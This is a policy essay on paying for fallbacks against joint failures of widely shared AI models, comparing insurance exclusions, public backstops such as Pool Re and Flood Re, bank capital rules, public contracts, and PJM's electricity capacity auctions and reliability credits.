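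Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion protects the insurer and restores the firm's £0.4 million incentive to buy a fallback, but if the firm then goes bankrupt, its victims get nothing.

Others, including Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, sell separate AI policies. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Policies at first didn't mention cyber attacks, then excluded them, and eventually separate cyber policies appeared. Risk & Insurance's *AI Cements Its Grip on Insurtech as Liability Questions Mount* presents this history as a useful but imperfect guide to AI insurance. After the CrowdStrike failure, Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the large companies' losses, so even a mature market for separate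 policies can leave most losses from a joint failure uninsured.

Insurers also need information they often cannot get. In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued that nobody can sensibly price the risk of a model that outsiders cannot evaluate, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as its main example. Without access, insurers may add a margin for the unknown, which raises prices for careful and careless firms alike (Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

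These warnings come from companies with something to sell. *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities* (Mixides, 2026) lists the white paper's partners as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI cover. The arithmetic of joint claims holds whoever presents it, but nobody has the loss data to say how large the claims would be.

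### The case for a public backstop

A government's one real advantage over an insurer is that it can borrow after a rare disaster and repay over decades, so it doesn't have to hold £1 billion in advance. It could cover the 1,000 customers for little more than the average loss of £20 million a year, whereas the private insurer would have to charge £80 million.

Governments also tend to step in whether or not they planned to. In September 2025, after a cyber attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories, the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to help protect its suppliers. A company that expects such help has less reason to pay for a fallback or for insurance, and the government collects no premium in advance for that help.

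A free government backstop can make this worse. Suppose the firm is fully liable, but the government pays everything above £30 million. A failure then costs the firm £30 million instead of £120 million, so the fallback saves it only £0.6 million a year, and it no longer buys the fallback it would have bought under liability alone. A free backstop also hides the danger of monoculture, because a firm using the most popular model pays no more than one using a model that few others use.

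The government could correct this by charging £1.8 million a year, the average cost of the losses it has taken on, and waiving the charge for firms whose fallback passes a joint test. Existing schemes differ on whether they charge in advance. The US government pays 80% of insured terrorism losses above each insurer's deductible and charges nothing in advance, though it can recover money afterwards. Britain's Pool Re collects premiums from insurers and pays the Treasury for its guarantee.

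Britain's Flood Re, which keeps home insurance affordable in areas at risk of flooding, excludes houses built since 2009 so that cheap cover does not encourage building on flood plains. A scheme for AI could cover existing services but refuse any deployer that later gives agents urgent work without a tested fallback.

The US nuclear industry pays for accidents with its own money before the public's. If an accident costs more than a plant's private insurance of $500 million, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. The arrangement would suit AI less well, because a failed model could cause losses for all the contributors at once, whereas a reactor accident usually leaves the other owners able to pay.

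It is probably too early for a large public scheme, since nobody knows what it would cost and private insurance capacity may grow. Investors already buy bonds that pay insurers after extreme cyber losses, as they do for hurricanes.

### Bank capital and public contracts

Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Some of this capital is for operational risk, which includes failed systems. Under international rules, the amount depends mainly on the bank's income, though regulators may also count its losses over the previous ten years. The EU and the UK have chosen not to count them, so a bank with an excellent fallback must hold as much of this capital as a bank with the same income and no fallback. Counting past losses would do little to address rare failures, since most ten-year records would contain none.

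Supervisors can, however, require extra capital from a particular bank. If capital costs a bank 8% a year more than other funding, an extra £7.5 million costs it £0.6 million a year, just enough to close the gap in the example. The supervisor could remove the requirement once the bank's fallback passed a joint test. Extra capital helps the bank survive an outage but does not keep payments going while the agents are down, so it should never count as a substitute for the fallback. Bank capital requirements also do not cover companies that are not banks.

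A government can use its own purchases in a similar way. If a hospital contract requires a tested fallback and would earn the firm £3 million a year, the firm will accept the £0.6 million loss on the fallback to get the contract. Private customers may also benefit, since the firm will often use the same systems for them.

This condition applies only to companies that want public contracts, and officials under pressure to save money may not enforce it. Public buyers can also create the dependence they should avoid. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered AI services to US federal agencies for $1. If hundreds of offices accept the same offers, they end up relying on the same few models. A central purchasing body could cap the share of urgent public work that any one model handles, which no individual hospital or agency can do.

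### How PJM pays for reserve power

Electricity markets go further and pay for the fallback itself. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. It pays power plants for electricity, and it also holds auctions in which plants commit to be available in a future year. Plants are paid for that commitment even if they hardly run. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to consumers.

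Until recently, PJM credited an ordinary plant with its maximum output times the share of time it had no unplanned outages. A 100-megawatt plant with a 5% outage rate could sell 95 megawatts. This method treated outages as independent. Plants with a 5% outage rate could sell the same amount whether a few of them were out at any time or all of them were out on the same 18 days a year.

At the peak of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, 24% of the generating capacity of the grid operator PJM was unexpectedly offline, and gas plants made up about 70% of the unplanned outages (Utility Dive). Cold had broken equipment at many plants, and gas was short. Counting plants that started late and reservoirs that PJM could not refill overnight, about 47,000 megawatts were unavailable on the morning of 24 December, when demand reached 130,000 megawatts. PJM avoided blackouts partly by cutting exports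 and paying customers to use less. The companies that organise such customer cuts had promised 7,400 megawatts but delivered 2,400 that day.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) records that PJM's winter study had projected more than enough capacity and that 99% of plant owners had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. But PJM often learned that a plant was broken only when it was due to start. Of the units that had not run in the previous four weeks, 70.5% had an unplanned outage during the storm. PJM recommended a test run before winter but did not require one.

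Plants pay a penalty for every five minutes they fall short in an emergency. In most of the region, the penalty was about $251 per megawatt, or roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour. A plant that had committed 100 megawatts and produced nothing during the 23 hours of emergency would have owed about $5.7 million, compared with the $1.8 million it would have earned for the whole year at that year's main auction price. Penalties totaled $1.8 billion for about 750 plants and other suppliers, or 83% of what those suppliers had earned from the auction.

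The penalty money goes to suppliers that deliver more than they owe. But penalties this large are hard to collect. S&P Global reports that PJM spread the bills over nine months to reduce the risk of defaults, and a settlement later cut the total to about $1.25 billion (PJM's *2023 in Review*). PJM also caps each supplier's yearly penalty. In 2024 it tied the cap to the auction price, so the deterrent is weaker in years when that price is low.

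### Credit for delivering under stress

The US energy regulator approved a new way to credit plants in January 2024. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024), PJM works out the credit in these steps:

1. It simulates demand hour by hour using weather records since 1993, together with how each type of plant would perform in that weather. Plants that fail together in the cold also do so in the simulation.
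2. It adjusts demand until shortages occur on one day in ten years, its standard for reliability.
3. It adds a small amount of one type of plant and measures how much the expected shortage shrinks.
4. It compares this with adding the same amount of an imaginary plant that never fails. If gas turbines shrink the shortage by 59% as much, their credit is 59%.
5. It adjusts the credit for each plant's own record in the riskiest hours, and repeats the exercise every year.

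The ratings below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction*, the first auction to use the new method, and from PJM's lists for 2028/29 and 2029/30.

| Type of plant | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 79% | 76% |
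| Four-hour battery | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 34% | 37% |
| Fixed solar panels | 9% | 7% | 6% |

The two rows for gas turbines are the most relevant to AI fallbacks because PJM is, in effect, paying to remove a common cause of failure. To earn the higher credit, a turbine must be able to start on a second fuel stored at the plant and run on it at full power for 16 hours on each of two consecutive days, so it no longer depends on the pipeline that other gas plants use. At the 2028/29 auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, the second fuel was worth about $1.4 million a year to a 100-megawatt turbine.

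American Municipal Power, a group of public utilities, called the method a "black box" that depends heavily on assumptions about the future. The turbine rating also fell from 67% to 59% in one year, and such changes make it hard for an investor to plan a plant that will run for 30 years. Some change in ratings is unavoidable, however, because a type of plant becomes less useful as more plants of that type fail at the same times.

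PJM did better in the severe storm of late January 2026, with a preliminary outage rate of 13% according to its *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). The improvement is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the new method works, because the new payments had applied for only eight months and gas production in the region fell by about 5%, compared with 30% in 2022. Coal plants failed more often than gas plants this time, at 18% against 12%, according to *Written Testimony of Michael Goggin* (2026). Goggin is a consultant who argues for renewable energy, but his figures are a good reason to recalculate the credits regularly, since the worst performers can change from one storm to the next.

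Paying more does not guarantee enough capacity either. PJM's July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, reached its price cap and committed $16.4 billion, up from $2.2 billion for 2024/25. It still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement, and new or enlarged plants supplied only about 525 megawatts (PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026)). Growing demand, largely from data centres, is part of the reason for the shortfall, and PJM notes that the price cap can discourage investment.

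### A capacity payment for AI fallbacks

An industry body could run a similar scheme for one kind of urgent work, such as payments. It would pay deployers according to how many urgent tasks per hour their fallback can complete when many agents have failed. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each fallback handles 300 tasks an hour when one deployer tests it alone. The headings show how much each event contributes to the urgent work that would otherwise go undone.

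| Fallback for an agent on Model X | Model X fails (50%) | Cloud region fails (30%) | Login service fails (20%) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X in another region, same login | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Model Y in the same region, same login | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Model Y in another region, own login | 40% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with reserved computing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

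If each fallback works on 99% of ordinary days, PJM's old method would have given all four a credit of 99%. Model Y without reserved computing delivers only 40% when Model X fails, because many other deployers switch to it at the same time. That figure would fall further if more of them chose it, and the payment would fall with it. (A real fallback would not earn 100%, since even nuclear plants don't.)

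If the scheme pays £2,000 a year for each credited task per hour, the first fallback earns £180,000 a year, the second £120,000 and the last £600,000, which is what the firm in the opening example needed.

Penalties are harder to copy because PJM has winter emergencies every few years, whereas an AI deployer might collect £600,000 a year for decades before a joint failure revealed that its fallback did not work. The scheme would therefore have to run surprise tests and penalise deployers that fail them. A signed checklist would not be enough, as 2022 showed. Deployers should also set money aside so that they can still pay a penalty after a joint failure has hurt them.

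Two differences limit the comparison. A megawatt from any plant can serve any customer the wires reach, but a bank's reserve staff cannot run a hospital's appointments, so different kinds of work would need separate schemes. Computing capacity is perhaps an exception, since many deployers can use it. PJM also has three decades of hourly weather data. There is no such record for AI, so the weights in the table would at first rest largely on judgement, and large payments should wait until incident reports provide a better basis for them.

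### When to pay and when to require

Payments have an advantage over uniform rules when firms' costs differ. Suppose a second firm would cause the same losses as the first, but its fallback would cost £3 million a year and save everyone a total of only £2.4 million. A rule that made both firms buy fallbacks would waste £0.6 million a year on the second. If each firm were instead offered £1 million, the first would accept and the second would decline. Payments work only if the payer can measure what it is buying, such as reserved computing or staff who have completed a set number of cases in a drill.

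Direct requirements deal with hidden dependence better than payments do. No one can price a shared login service that no one knows about, and a firm paid for having an independent fallback has a reason not to look for one. Regulators should therefore require firms to disclose shared components and take part in joint tests, and base any payments on the results. The electricity industry also combines requirements with payments. Mandatory standards for preparing power plants for winter, in effect since April 2023, apply alongside PJM's payments. PJM's rules also call for a special backstop auction if three auctions in a row fall well short of the capacity requirement, and two already have.

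Requirements are also safer than payments where a failure could kill people, because a firm can turn down a payment. A hospital, for example, should not be able to go without a fallback for checking prescriptions because it finds the payment too small.

If taxpayers fund the payments, handing urgent work to agents becomes cheaper than it should be. Companies may then do it sooner and on a larger scale, which could increase the amount of work that one event can stop. A levy on deployers avoids this if it rises with the amount of urgent work they give to agents and with the share of the market that depends on the same model. A deployer could then reduce its bill by choosing a less common model or by keeping people involved in the work.
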